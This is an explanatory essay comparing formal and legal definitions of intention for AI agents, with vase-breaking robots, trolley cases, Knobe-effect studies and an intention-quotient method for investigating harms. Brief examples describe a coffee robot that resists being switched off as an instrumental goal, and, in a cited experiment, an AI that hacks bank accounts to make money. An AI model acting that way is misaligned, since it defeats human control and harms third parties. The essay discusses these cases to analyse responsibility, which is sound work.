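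The choice of alternatives matters a great deal to someone investigating harm. If we compare the short path only with waiting at the junction, the robot that earns 3 for breaking the vase counts as intending to deliver the parcel but not to break the vase. The delivery was intended because, once we guarantee it, waiting is worth 10, which is more than the 9.9 for the short path. The breakage would count as intended only if its reward were above about 3.3. An investigator should include an alternative, such as the long path, that would have done the same job without the harm.

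Because the empty set is smaller than any other, Condition 2 also requires the agent's action to be strictly better than every alternative in the reference set before we fix anything. If it isn't, the agent intended none of the action's results. When Ben takes one of several identical candies, he intends nothing by it if the other candies are in the reference set. If going without is the only alternative, he intends to have a candy. The definition does worse with the traveller who boards the train to New York despite the concert near home. If the concert is in the reference set, she does not even intend to see the musical she is travelling to see. The definition of intended results therefore has the same trouble with plans and weakness of will as the best-option test.

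### The variables in the model

The choice of variables can also change which results count as intended. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one man. The person who pulls the lever does not intend his death, because she would have pulled it even if he were going to survive.

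In the loop version, the side track rejoins the main track before the five people, and they survive only because the trolley hits the man and stops. People usually judge pulling the lever less acceptable in this case. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show two ways to model it.

Suppose first that the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man, the man dying and the trolley stopping. The hit causes both the death and the stop. If we guarantee the hit, the trolley stops without anyone pulling the lever, so the agent intended to hit him. If we guarantee only his death, the trolley keeps going and kills the five as well, so the agent did not intend to kill him.

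Now suppose the model has no separate variable for the hit, and the man's death stops the trolley. Guaranteeing his death saves the five, so she intended to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this model is appropriate if she cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

This dependence on variables is more worrying than the dependence on alternatives. Almost anyone who harms somebody as a means to an end could describe the results finely enough to claim that they didn't intend the harm. If the vase blocked the only path and the robot drove straight through it, we could say that the robot intended to move the vase out of the way but not to break it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's suggestion at least lets investigators check whether the robot's own model of the world distinguishes a moved vase from a broken one, just as they can check which options its planner compared.

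Leaving out a variable can also hide an end that the agent plainly has. Suppose a student values good grades at 10, a job at 10 and studying at −1. Good grades will get her the job, so studying is worth 19 in total. If we guarantee the grades, the job follows and not studying is worth 20. If we guarantee only the job, not studying is worth 10. The grades are therefore a smallest set by themselves and the job belongs to none, so by this definition she did not intend to get the job. Sander Beckers pointed out this problem to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. They solve it by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her, and assigning the value of 10 to that instead of to the grades. Not studying is then better only if we guarantee both the accomplishment and the job, so she intended both. The repair is reasonable, but they knew that a variable was missing only because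 the original answer was obviously wrong. An investigator studying an unfamiliar AI system may not be able to tell that an answer is wrong.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared their theory with what people say about cases like these. In the 2015 experiments, more participants thought it permissible to pull the lever when more people were on the main track, or when the one person there was the agent's brother. These findings suggest that people consider an agent's utilities when judging what is permissible, but they are weaker evidence that people identify intended results by looking for smallest sets.

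### Means to an end

The loop case shows that an agent can intend a result without wanting it for its own sake. Ward and colleagues say a good definition of intention must imply that an agent that intends an end also intends whatever it has to bring about first.

One example is a robot that fetches coffee. To succeed, it has to get some beans, operate an espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off too soon. The robot intended to get the beans because, if they were going to arrive anyway, a plan that left out getting them would be just as good. For the same reason, it intended to stay switched on. AI safety researchers call aims like these instrumental goals. Such goals matter because a robot may resist being switched off even though nobody rewards it for staying on.

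A causal model can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend a result only if a path of arrows runs from its decision to the result and from there to its utility, which gives a quick way to rule out some results. In Bob's graph, arrows run from the fire to the insurance money and from the money to his utility. An arrow also runs from the fire to Alice's car, but no path leads from the car to his utility, so he cannot have intended to destroy it.

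A path shows only that a result could have been intended. Ward and colleagues prove that, for any graph with such a path, some choice of equations and probabilities would make the result intended. The graph must also correctly represent what the agent values. If Bob secretly hated Alice, the graph would be missing an arrow from her car to his utility.

Everitt and colleagues had earlier given the same condition for what they call an instrumental control incentive. An agent has one if it would gain or lose from being able to control a variable separately from the other effects of its decision. But this incentive is a feature of the situation under the best policies, whereas an intention explains why an agent chose its policy.

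### The user who falls asleep

Ward and colleagues find two faults in Definition 4.8. Under it, an agent can count as intending results it could not influence, and can fail to count as intending the results it acted to bring about.

One example is a recommender system that earns a reward when a user watches a video. Half its users like comedy and half like drama, and the system knows each user's taste. Users who are awake watch any video that matches their taste and any addictive video. The system shows everyone addictive videos. Some users fall asleep with the app running, which earns the system a large reward whatever it shows.

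In a numerical example, 10% of users fall asleep, and the system earns 3 for each of them, 1 for each user who watches awake, and 0 for anyone who doesn't watch. Showing addictive videos earns 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 per user on average. If the system always showed comedy, awake drama fans would stop watching and the average would fall to 0.75.

By Definition 4.4, the system intends to affect whether users watch. By Definition 4.8, it intends the best possible value, which is for the user to be asleep with the app running. But the system cannot make anyone fall asleep. The definition also does not count it as intending people to watch while awake, even though it shows addictive videos for that purpose. We might say that it hopes they will fall asleep, but that hope would not explain its choice of videos.

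Ward and colleagues avoid both faults by asking in which circumstances the agent intended a result. They also apply their definition to policies, so that it covers what an agent would do in each situation. An agent following policy π intentionally causes a result in circumstances e if we can find a set of results, including this one, and a set of circumstances for each of them, such that:

1. The circumstances in which we fix this result include e.
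2. EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with those results fixed in those circumstances) for some alternative policy π′.
3. No smaller choice of results or circumstances meets condition 2.

One alternative to showing addictive videos is always showing comedy. If we guarantee that awake drama fans will watch, comedy also earns 1.2, so the system intentionally causes these users to watch. Comparing addictive videos with always showing drama gives the same answer for awake comedy fans. Condition 3 excludes sleeping users because guaranteeing that their apps stay on changes nothing, as they would have stayed on anyway.

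The two definitions also treat failure differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner ask what an agent was trying to bring about, so the doctor intended a cure even though the patient died. Ward and colleagues ask which of the results that occur in given circumstances the agent caused intentionally. By their definition, the doctor did not intentionally cause the death, but we can tell that the operation was meant as a cure only by looking at the circumstances in which it would have worked.

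Condition 3 can give odd answers of its own. Suppose the delivery robot loses 2 if it breaks the vase, so that the short path is worth 8.4 and the long path 8. Suppose also that there are only two possible circumstances, one where the short path would break the vase and one where it wouldn't. If we fix the journey time only where the vase would survive, the long path is worth 8.7, which is more than the short path. If we fix it only where the vase would break, the long path is worth 8.3, which is less. The robot therefore counts as saving time intentionally when the vase survives but not when it breaks, although it took the short path for the same reason both times. The oddity disappears if we divide the circumstances into ten equally likely ones, three of which involve a breakage. Fixing the time in any four of them is then just enough, so saving time counts as intended in all ten. Investigators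 who use this definition should check whether their answer would change if they divided the circumstances more finely.

### What an agent believes it causes

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes a result, its decision is an actual cause of that result in its own model of the world. The agent therefore does not intend results it could not have foreseen, even if it caused them. The theorem concerns the agent's beliefs, so an agent with a false model can intend a result that its action could never have produced.

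They derive a simpler claim from the theorem, that if a result would have been the same under every policy, the agent did not intentionally cause it. This claim gives the right answer for the sleeping user, but it does not hold in general. The case of Jones and Smith is a counterexample if Jones knows that Black will persuade him to shoot Smith unless he poisons Smith.

Suppose Smith's death is worth 10 to Jones, and having to shoot him subtracts 5. Poisoning Smith is then worth 10. If Jones doesn't poison the drink, he will end up shooting Smith, which is worth 5.

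| What we fix | Value to Jones of leaving the drink alone |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 5 |
| Smith dies | 5 |
| Nobody shoots Smith | 0, because Smith lives |
| Smith dies and nobody shoots him | 10 |

Only the last row matches the value of poisoning Smith. By Ward and colleagues' own definition, Jones therefore intentionally causes Smith's death, even though Smith would have died whatever Jones did. This also seems right, since Jones poisoned the drink to kill him.

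The theorem still holds in this case. In the theory of actual causation that Ward and colleagues use, we can hold some facts constant when we ask what would have happened otherwise. Nobody shot Smith. If we hold that constant, he would have lived had Jones not poisoned him, so the poisoning was an actual cause of his death. The proof of the simpler claim leaves out this possibility. An investigator therefore should not rule out that a software agent intended to delete a file just because a backup process would have deleted it anyway.

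### Finding intentions without assuming a rational agent

Both definitions depend on expected utilities. *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) tries to do without utilities. It represents an agent by a rule that sets one variable according to the value another would have had if the agent had not intervened. The rule need not be optimal or even sensible.

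The model has two linked copies of the same situation, one with the agent's intervention and one without it. In one example, the weather and a heater both affect a room's temperature, but the weather has no effect on the heater. If the heater comes on whenever the weather is bad, somebody may be checking how cold the room would otherwise be and switching the heater on. An unexpected correlation like this is evidence of an agent, provided the causal model is right. Finding no such correlation does not rule out an agent.

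Compagno and Zennaro turn Compagno's question about the cook and the stove into an experiment to find out what the agent is aiming at. They propose changing each result of the action and seeing whether the agent then acts differently. Ward and colleagues use the same idea in a behavioural version of their own definition.

Compagno and Zennaro criticise earlier models for adding the agent's intention as a variable, with arrows from results back to the action, which creates a loop. They mention Ward and colleagues' work here, but those models contain no loops by definition. Their stronger criticism is that treating an agent as one more mechanism makes it difficult to separate what would happen without the agent's influence from what the agent causes.

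Their proposal, too, makes strong assumptions, namely that the agent knows the true causal structure and that its surroundings will not change much before it acts. They say that handling agents that may be mistaken requires modeling what the agent believes, and cite Halpern and Friedenberg's *Intents in Actions* (2025), from a conference on AI and law.

So far, their definition also covers only agents with a single goal. The robot that earns 3 for breaking the vase still prefers the short path if we make only the vase's fate or only the journey time the same on both paths. The preference disappears only when we make both the same. An investigator who changed one result at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that the robot had not meant to break the vase. Compagno and Zennaro suggest testing every combination of results, but concede that this would take too long in large systems.

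## Side effects the agent foresaw

Bob knew that burning his garage would destroy Alice's car, and he lit the fire anyway. The car's destruction was therefore hardly an accident, even though he was not aiming at it. Results that an agent foresees and accepts but does not want fall between intended results and accidents.

When an agent ranks whole options, the ranking already includes the side effects it foresaw. Bob compared burning the garage, which would also destroy Alice's car, with leaving both alone. He preferred burning the garage to every option that spared the car, so he accepted the car's destruction.

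How much this tells us about Bob depends on his other options. The fire was worth 30 to him before he counted the car, so lighting it shows only that he valued sparing the car at less than 30. Suppose he could have persuaded Alice to park elsewhere that night, and the extra suspicion would have made the plan worth 1 less to him. If he didn't, he valued sparing the car at less than 1. Investigators can find out how little an agent cared about a side effect by looking at the ways of avoiding it that the agent passed over, and finding the one that would have required the agent to give up the least.

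### Levels of intent

Criminal law distinguishes several levels of fault. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) adapts the highest of them to programs that learn their own behaviour, drawing mainly on English and American law. The table applies the levels to the delivery robot, from most to least serious.

| Level | What it requires | The robot's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
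| Direct intent | The result was the agent's aim, or a means to it | It takes the short path in order to break the vase |
| Oblique intent | The agent knew that the result was almost certain to accompany its aim | It takes the short path to save time, sure that it will break the vase |
| Recklessness | The agent knew of an unreasonable risk and took it | It thinks the risk is 30% and goes anyway |
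| Negligence | The agent should have known of the risk, whether or not it did | It thinks the risk is 2% when it should have known better |
| Strict liability | The agent caused the harm | It breaks the vase |

Ashton also defines ulterior intent, an intention to do something later if certain conditions arise. A program with a fixed policy is arguably committed in advance to everything the policy prescribes. If it would commit a crime in some rare situation, it might therefore count as attempting that crime from the day its owner switched it on. Ashton warns that this could cause unexpected problems.

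Ashton thinks we can ask what an agent intended only if it can choose actions, prefer some states of the world to others, and predict results with its own causal model. Some learning programs estimate how much reward each action will bring without predicting what the action will cause, which makes it hard to say what they foresaw.

Ashton then sets twelve requirements for a definition of intent:

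1. The agent is aware of what it intends, or could be.
2. It was free to choose another action.
3. It has acted. Planning to buy a lottery ticket is not yet intending to win.
4. Its action causes the result. A football fan who cannot affect a match cannot intend his team to win.
5. It foresees that its action can cause the result.
6. The result need not be likely. An assassin who fires from very far away still intends to kill.
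7. An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means. An English court held that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had intended to corrupt him.
8. Side effects can be obliquely intended.
9. Intending a future result requires a commitment to act.
10. The agent's own beliefs determine what it could foresee.
11. The intention must exist at the time of the action.
12. Intent does not depend on success.

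Ashton's definition of direct intent is too broad to keep these levels apart. It requires that the agent had alternatives, could observe the result, and foresaw that its action could cause that result. The agent must also either have aimed at the result or have had an alternative that it thought less likely to cause it. Under this definition, a commuter who drives to work knowing she could crash directly intends to crash, because she could have stayed at home, where a crash was less likely. Ashton defends the last clause by noting that courts infer aims from conduct, as when someone fires a loaded gun at another person's head. Conduct is reasonable evidence of an aim, but a person can take an avoidable risk without aiming at the harm. The guarantee test for intended results avoids this mistake. A robot that gains nothing from breaking the vase would take the short path even if the vase were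 going to break anyway, so the test does not count the breakage as intended.

### The near-certainty standard

The standard example of oblique intent is a man who plants a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. He does not need the passengers to die, and *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* shows that earlier formal accounts do not count their deaths as intended. But few people would want a court to treat him more leniently than an ordinary murderer.

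The English courts settled in *R v Woollin* that a jury in such cases may infer intent only if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and the defendant knew it. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American state laws, someone similarly acts "knowingly" if he is aware that a result is practically certain, and neither rule gives a percentage for that certainty.

An unreliable bomb makes the standard harder to apply. Suppose the bomber thinks it has a 10% chance of exploding. The passengers' deaths are far from certain when he plants it, but almost certain if his plan succeeds. Ashton therefore counts them as obliquely intended, following a 1993 proposal by the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to English law. The verdict depends on what the bomber believed when he acted, so it stays the same if the bomb fails to explode or if an undercover officer sold him a fake.

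Foreseeing a side effect as nearly certain cannot be enough by itself to make it intended, though. Ashton discusses a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury but that the fire would kill the child. We would not want to say that he intended serious harm. Ashton accepts that nobody obliquely intends a result that he is acting to avoid, but leaves this exception out of his formal definition. We can get the exception by comparing the father's options. If we count death as serious harm, every option included serious harm, so he did not prefer an option with serious harm to one without it.

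Oblique intent may be easier to establish than direct intent, because a court need not identify exactly what the program was aiming at. It need only find that the program was aiming at something other than the harm and foresaw that the harm was almost certain. Ashton expects programs to cause harm this way more often than by aiming at it, since they pursue narrow objectives without much common sense.

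### Recklessness and negligence

The delivery robot estimated a 30% chance of breaking the vase, which is too low for oblique intent. Its beliefs determine whether it knew about the risk, but whether it was reckless also depends on whether taking the risk was reasonable by an outside standard.

We can roughly distinguish recklessness from negligence by changing one part of the expected-utility calculation at a time. Suppose the robot ranks the short path first because it loses only 2 for a broken vase, when its developers should have made it lose 20. To test for recklessness, we keep its beliefs and raise the penalty to 20. The long path then ranks first, so the robot knowingly took a risk that it should have avoided. To test for negligence, we keep the proper penalty and correct the robot's beliefs. The robot that put the risk at 2% would have taken the long path if it had known the real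 figure. The law does not calculate fault like this, and the Model Penal Code reserves recklessness for gross departures from how a law-abiding person would behave.

No single probability can mark the boundary of recklessness. As Ashton points out, a 0.5% chance of breaking a window is not comparable to a 0.5% chance of killing someone. Repetition also matters for machines. If a robot has a 0.5% chance of breaking something on each trip, it has a 99.3% chance of breaking at least one thing in 1,000 independent trips. A company that knowingly deploys the robot for all those trips can be nearly certain that it will break something, so the policy may look like oblique intent even though each trip looks like a small risk.

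### The chairman and the environment

Ordinary judgements about side effects do not fit any of these definitions neatly. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as possible. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment. About half the participants instead read a version in which the programme helps the environment and the chairman says he doesn't care about that either.

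Most of those who read about the harm (82%) said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar pattern among 42 people who read about a lieutenant sending soldiers into or out of the line of fire. Across both experiments, readers gave the harmful agents an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise.

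The result held up when Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder repeated the chairman experiment with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany (*Quantifying the Knobe effect*, 2026). In the harm case, 90.5% said the chairman acted intentionally, compared with 7.5% in the help case. This gap was about 20 percentage points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among natives, and about 11 points larger among managers than among non-managers.

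These answers are a problem for any definition of intention that depends only on an agent's preferences. Suppose the profit is worth 10 to the chairman and the environment is worth nothing to him. In both stories, starting the programme is worth 10 and doing nothing is worth 0. His beliefs are also the same in both, since he expects the side effect each time.

| Standard | Did he intentionally harm the environment? | Did he intentionally help it? |
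| --- | --- | --- |
| The result was his aim or a means to it | No | No |
| He knew it was almost certain | Yes | Yes |
| What most people say | Yes | No |

A definition that uses only the chairman's preferences and beliefs has to give the same answer in both columns. To match what most people say, it would also need to depend on whether the side effect was good or bad.

### Mistake, inference or moral concept

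Some philosophers and psychologists reply that people are mistaken, because their wish to blame the chairman distorts their view of his mind. Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti, Zucchelli and colleagues (2025), in *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?*, found that people who reasoned more deliberately, or took longer to answer, were less likely to call bad side effects intentional. We would expect this result if the judgements were biased, but it does not show what would cause the bias. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* attributes judgements about harm to emotion and those about help to beliefs about what is statistically normal. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* disputes the role of emotion.

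Another reply is that people think the chairman's attitudes differ between the stories. Suppose an ordinary person would value the harm at −15 and the benefit at 15. She would reject the harmful programme, which is worth −5 to her overall, and accept the helpful one. Readers might reasonably infer that the chairman's priorities are unusual if he starts the harmful programme, but not if he starts the helpful one, since anyone might do that. But he says in both stories that he does not care about the outcome. According to *Moral judgment as information processing*, people are also more likely to say that he *knew* about the outcome when it was harmful. His priorities cannot explain that difference, because the vice-president told him about the outcome in both stories.

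Knobe thinks that moral considerations help determine how we apply the word "intentionally". If he is right, the answers need not be mistaken, and a definition based on preferences leaves out part of the ordinary concept. In *The Side-Effect Effect in Children Is Robust*, Rakoczy, Behne and colleagues (2015) found the effect in children aged four and five and concluded that it is not specific to moral side effects, so breaking other kinds of norm may matter too.

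For someone investigating a machine, it seems better to ask separately what the agent was aiming at, what it knowingly accepted, and whether accepting it was wrong, because a word that combines all three would be less useful for finding a fault. Courts cannot avoid the ordinary concept of intent so easily, since English judges generally leave juries to apply the word without a definition.

### How people judge machines

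People readily apply the ordinary concept of intentional action to agents that are not individual humans. *The Group Knobe Effect* (Michael and Szigeti, 2018) described a company board that adopted a programme all its members personally opposed. When the programme harmed the environment, 76% of readers said the board caused this effect intentionally, compared with 23% when the programme helped the environment.

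In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) had 513 participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that makes its own decisions. The stories also varied in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether anyone fell ill. Jarvis's knowledge had by far the largest effect on how wrong people thought the action was, while the kind of agent made no significant difference overall. The published version reports that people attributed similar mental states to all three kinds of agent. When given the option of saying that the robot "knew" only in a metaphorical sense, they were unwilling to take it.

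All of Jarvis's side effects were bad, so this experiment could not reveal Knobe's asymmetry. Kegel and Ghanem (2024), in *You Did That on Purpose!*, tested for it directly and found it for a human and an android (a robot that closely resembles a person), but not for a less lifelike humanoid robot. Making a robot look more human does not change how it ranks its options, so this result is a reason to be cautious about using people's judgements of intent as evidence of what a machine intended.

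*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports a more recent experiment, in which a user asks an AI system to make money and it does so by hacking bank accounts. The 50 participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. They also rated the AI's ability to foresee the losses higher than the user's, at 68 to 38. The experiment did not measure judgments of intent, and the hacking was the AI's chosen means rather than a side effect. Still, the results suggest that people will hold a system responsible for how it pursues a harmless goal that somebody else gave it.

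### Can an agent intend the blow but not the injury?

Suppose a security robot hits a burglar on the head to stop him from escaping, certain that the blow will fracture his skull. The robot would have had no reason to hit him if he were going to stop anyway, but it would still have hit him if his skull were going to fracture anyway without stopping him. The guarantee test therefore implies that the robot intended to stop him but not to injure him, which is similar to the test's result for the man on the looped track. Many people would find this absurd, because such a heavy blow seems too close to the injury for anyone to intend one without the other. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness.

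If an agent intends whatever it knows is almost certain to follow from what it intends, then a patient who has a tooth pulled intends the pain in the same sense as the cure. This definition would also erase the distinction between means and foreseen side effects, which matters to defenders of the doctrine of double effect. They think it is sometimes permissible to cause harm as a side effect but not as a means.

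A narrower proposal counts a result as intended only if it is inseparable from what the agent intends. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that even this is too broad. In one of their examples, a clerk works at a station with two platforms, and one train leaves each platform every hour. A customer asks for a ticket for train (2;13), which the clerk knows is the only train that leaves platform 2 at 13:00. He intends to hand over a ticket for train (2;13), but he does not intend to hand over one for a 13:00 departure, since he is only looking for the right number in a pile of 48 tickets.

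Khaitovich and Özgün also describe a patient who will certainly lose his teeth without treatment and has a 50% chance of losing them with it. By agreeing to the treatment, he intends to have a 50% chance of saving his teeth. He does not intend the 50% chance of losing them, although he knows the two go together. In their view, this is because he can reduce the risk to 50% but has no control over the rest.

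Their logic is called hyperintensional because it can treat two statements differently even when they are true in exactly the same situations. An agent intends that p if two conditions hold:

1. p is true in every situation in which the agent's intention is fulfilled.
2. Bringing about p is at least part of a solution to the problem that the agent is trying to solve.

Both descriptions of the ticket meet condition 1, but only the train number meets condition 2, because the clerk's problem is which number to pick. An agent intends only those consequences of what it intends that also help solve its problem. The guarantee test cannot distinguish equivalent results in this way, because fixing one also fixes the other.

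Under this logic, whether the security robot intended the fracture depends on the problem its planner was solving. If the planner was searching for a way to stop the burglar, the fracture was not part of the solution, even if the blow was certain to cause it. If the planner was comparing blows by how badly each would injure him, the fracture was part of the solution. Investigators could look for this difference in the planner's records. But the logic takes the agent's problem as given, so a developer could describe the problem narrowly and claim that the robot intended very little.

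Courts can avoid this difficulty by applying oblique intent, under which the fracture counts as intended because the robot was certain that hitting the burglar would fracture his skull. Defenders of double effect still have to decide whether the fracture was a means or a side effect.

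## How much control the agent had over the result

Taking the path most likely to break a vase can suggest that a robot wanted to break it, but it tells us almost nothing about what the robot wanted if the vase was nearly as likely to break anyway. Suppose the vase stands on a loose shelf by an open window and has a 90% chance of falling if the robot stays away, and a 92% chance if the robot takes the short path. A robot that wanted the vase broken would gain very little by taking the short path, and a robot that didn't care would have little reason to avoid it.

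An action is weaker evidence of intent when it has less effect on the chance of the result. In the earlier model, where an agent makes worse mistakes less often, consider a robot with a β of 10 that values breaking the vase at 1 and must choose between two paths. It takes the short path 55% of the time if that adds 2 percentage points to the chance of breakage, and 99.8% of the time if it adds 60. A robot that doesn't care about the vase takes each path half the time. Seeing the robot take the short path therefore multiplies the odds that it wanted the breakage by 1.1 in the 2-point case and by 2 in the 60-point case. Seeing it take the long path multiplies them by 0.9 in the 2-point case and by about 0.005 in the 60-point case, which is strong evidence that it didn't want the breakage.

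An agent with little control over a result may still have intended it. Jones, for example, poisoned Smith in order to kill him, although Smith would have died anyway. When an agent has little control, its choice is poor evidence of its intent, and investigators need to look for better evidence.

### Scope of agency and the intention quotient

In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) propose a measure that takes the agent's control into account. They model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which lists the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, and the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so a state has to include everything about the past that affects what happens next.

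The event under investigation is a set of states, such as all those in which the vase is broken. For any state s, software called a probabilistic model checker can calculate three probabilities of reaching the event:

- Pmax(s), if the agent followed the policy most likely to bring it about
- Pmin(s), if the agent followed the policy least likely to bring it about
- Pπ(s), if the agent follows its actual policy, π

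The scope of agency is the difference that the agent's choices could make:

σ(s) = Pmax(s) − Pmin(s)

The intention quotient measures where the agent's policy falls between the two extremes:

ρ(s) = [Pπ(s) − Pmin(s)] / [Pmax(s) − Pmin(s)]

A quotient of 1 means that no policy would have made the event more likely, and a quotient of 0 means that none would have made it less likely. For a record of several states, Cano Córdoba and colleagues take the ordinary average of the scopes. They average the quotients by weighting each by its scope, so that states where the agent had more control count for more.

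In their case study, when the average scope is at least 0.5, they report evidence of intentional behaviour if the quotient is at least 0.75 and evidence of non-intentional behaviour if it is at most 0.25. In all other cases, they report that there is not enough evidence.

Suppose the delivery robot breaks a vase, and we have these probabilities of breakage for three moments beforehand:

| Moment | Pmin | Pmax | Pπ | Scope | Quotient |
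| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the junction | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Two metres from the vase | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Touching the vase | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The average scope is 1.65 / 3 = 0.55. Multiplying each quotient by its scope gives Pπ − Pmin, so the weighted quotient is (0.60 + 0.72 + 0.01) / 1.65 = 0.81. Both figures pass their thresholds, so there is evidence that the robot broke the vase intentionally. An unweighted average of the quotients would be only 0.62, because the robot swerved at the last moment. The swerve counts for little in the weighted average because by then almost nothing could have saved the vase.

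### A car that hits a pedestrian

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the method on a simulation in which a car hits a pedestrian who steps out at a crosswalk. The street is slippery, and a parked truck blocks the car's view. At each step the car can brake, accelerate or coast, and the model has about 120,000 states. When calculating the highest and lowest probabilities of a collision, they left out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. Otherwise they would have been comparing the car with one that avoids collisions by not driving.

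Cano Córdoba and his colleagues compared three driving policies. His 2025 doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, explains their design. The first car tries to reach the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance. The second drives recklessly, ignoring where the pedestrian is, and the third drives cautiously.

In the original collision, the first car had a quotient of 0.73 but a scope of only 0.18. The road was so slippery and the view so poor that even a careful driver could not have reduced the risk much. Because the scope was so low, there was too little evidence for a verdict, even though the designers had built this car to hit people.

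The next step was to generate counterfactual scenarios, which are variations on what happened. Cano Córdoba and colleagues describe three ways to do this. An expert can suggest questions, such as what would have happened if the pedestrian had been visible earlier. An analyst can choose some variables and let a program vary them within set ranges. Or a program can search for sequences of states that are close to the original by some distance measure.

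They used the second way, varying where the slippery stretch began and ended, how slippery it was, how readily the pedestrian stepped in front of cars, and whether the truck blocked the view. The program added five scenarios at a time until the averages supported a verdict or there were 100 scenarios.

| Car | Scenarios used | Quotient | Scope | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intentional behaviour |
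| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence of non-intentional behaviour |

These verdicts match how the cars were designed. But the test used only three purpose-built cars on one street, so we can't tell how often the method would be wrong about a car whose aims nobody knew. The thesis suggests also asking people how intentional each agent's behaviour seems and comparing their answers with the scores.

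The evidence against the first car came mostly from scenarios that did not happen. In those scenarios, the car tends to hit pedestrians when it has enough control. To conclude that it hit this pedestrian on purpose, we must also assume that the same tendency influenced what it did on the slippery road. We had to make a similar assumption to apply the results of the repeated-choice test to a single action.

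The choice of scenarios also affects whether the method produces a verdict. In repeated runs for the first car, the quotient averaged 0.78 after five extra scenarios, which was already high enough, but it took another fifteen to bring the average scope up to 0.5. Scope is higher when the road is drier, the view is clear and the pedestrian is bolder, so an analyst who picked more scenarios like these would reach a verdict sooner. Investigators should therefore settle the ranges before they see any scores.

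They should also check how the model defines the event. Under the printed definition, a collision occurs whenever the car and pedestrian are within 5 metres of each other along the street *or* across it. A car at the far end of the street could then count as hitting a pedestrian standing in its lane. The "or" should presumably be "and", but even then some near misses would count as collisions.

### Thresholds, recklessness and commitment

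*Towards Responsible AI* calls the three thresholds reasonable but arbitrary and recommends that everyone involved agree on them beforehand. The thresholds could be stricter for a criminal charge, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, than for a civil claim.

The thesis also suggests that a middling quotient can indicate recklessness or negligence. A driver who wants to hit a pedestrian waits until the pedestrian is vulnerable, while a reckless driver drives the same way wherever the pedestrian is. The second car's quotient of 0.53 fits this. However, the thesis gives three reasons why an agent that intends an event might not follow the best policy for causing it: its training may have stopped too early, it may be balancing several goals, or it may have trained in a slightly different environment. Any of these could produce a quotient of 0.53, so a middling quotient cannot show by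 itself that a driver was reckless.

Another addition is a definition of commitment. It resembles Cohen and Levesque's idea of a persistent goal, although the thesis does not adopt their definition of intention and uses probabilities where they use beliefs. An agent is committed to an event if, from some point in the record onward, its quotient is at least δ_I at every moment when both of these hold:

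1. Pmax is above δ_B, so the event is still reasonably possible.
2. Pmin is below 1 − δ_B, so the event is not yet almost certain.

If we set δ_I at 0.7 and δ_B at 0.1, the robot in the vase example was committed to breaking the vase from the junction onward. Its quotient was high enough at the first two moments, and the low quotient at the third doesn't count because the vase already had a 95% chance of breaking.

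As written, the definition is too easy to satisfy. It allows the starting point to be the last moment of the record. If the record ends with the vase broken, condition 2 fails at that moment and the quotient no longer matters, so any robot that breaks a vase counts as having been committed to breaking it. Investigators could avoid this by asking how early the commitment began and how much control the agent had after that.

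### Optimization power

Both the scope of agency and the intention quotient depend on what the agent could have done instead. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks outcomes rather than actions. We list the possible outcomes in order of the agent's preferences, find the fraction that are at least as good as the one that occurred, and convert this fraction to bits:

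optimization power = log₂(1 / fraction at least as good)

If the outcome is in the top 1/1024 of the ranking, the agent gets 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If it is the second best of eight outcomes, the agent gets 2 bits, because two of the eight, or 1/2², are at least as good.

Yudkowsky interprets the score as how surprising the result would be if nothing had been steering towards it. A high score is then evidence that something was. But one reader pointed out that we also need to know how likely the result would be if something *had* been steering. Suppose any agent that wanted a certain kind of result would score at least 100 bits. A score of 10 bits is then evidence that no such agent was involved, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

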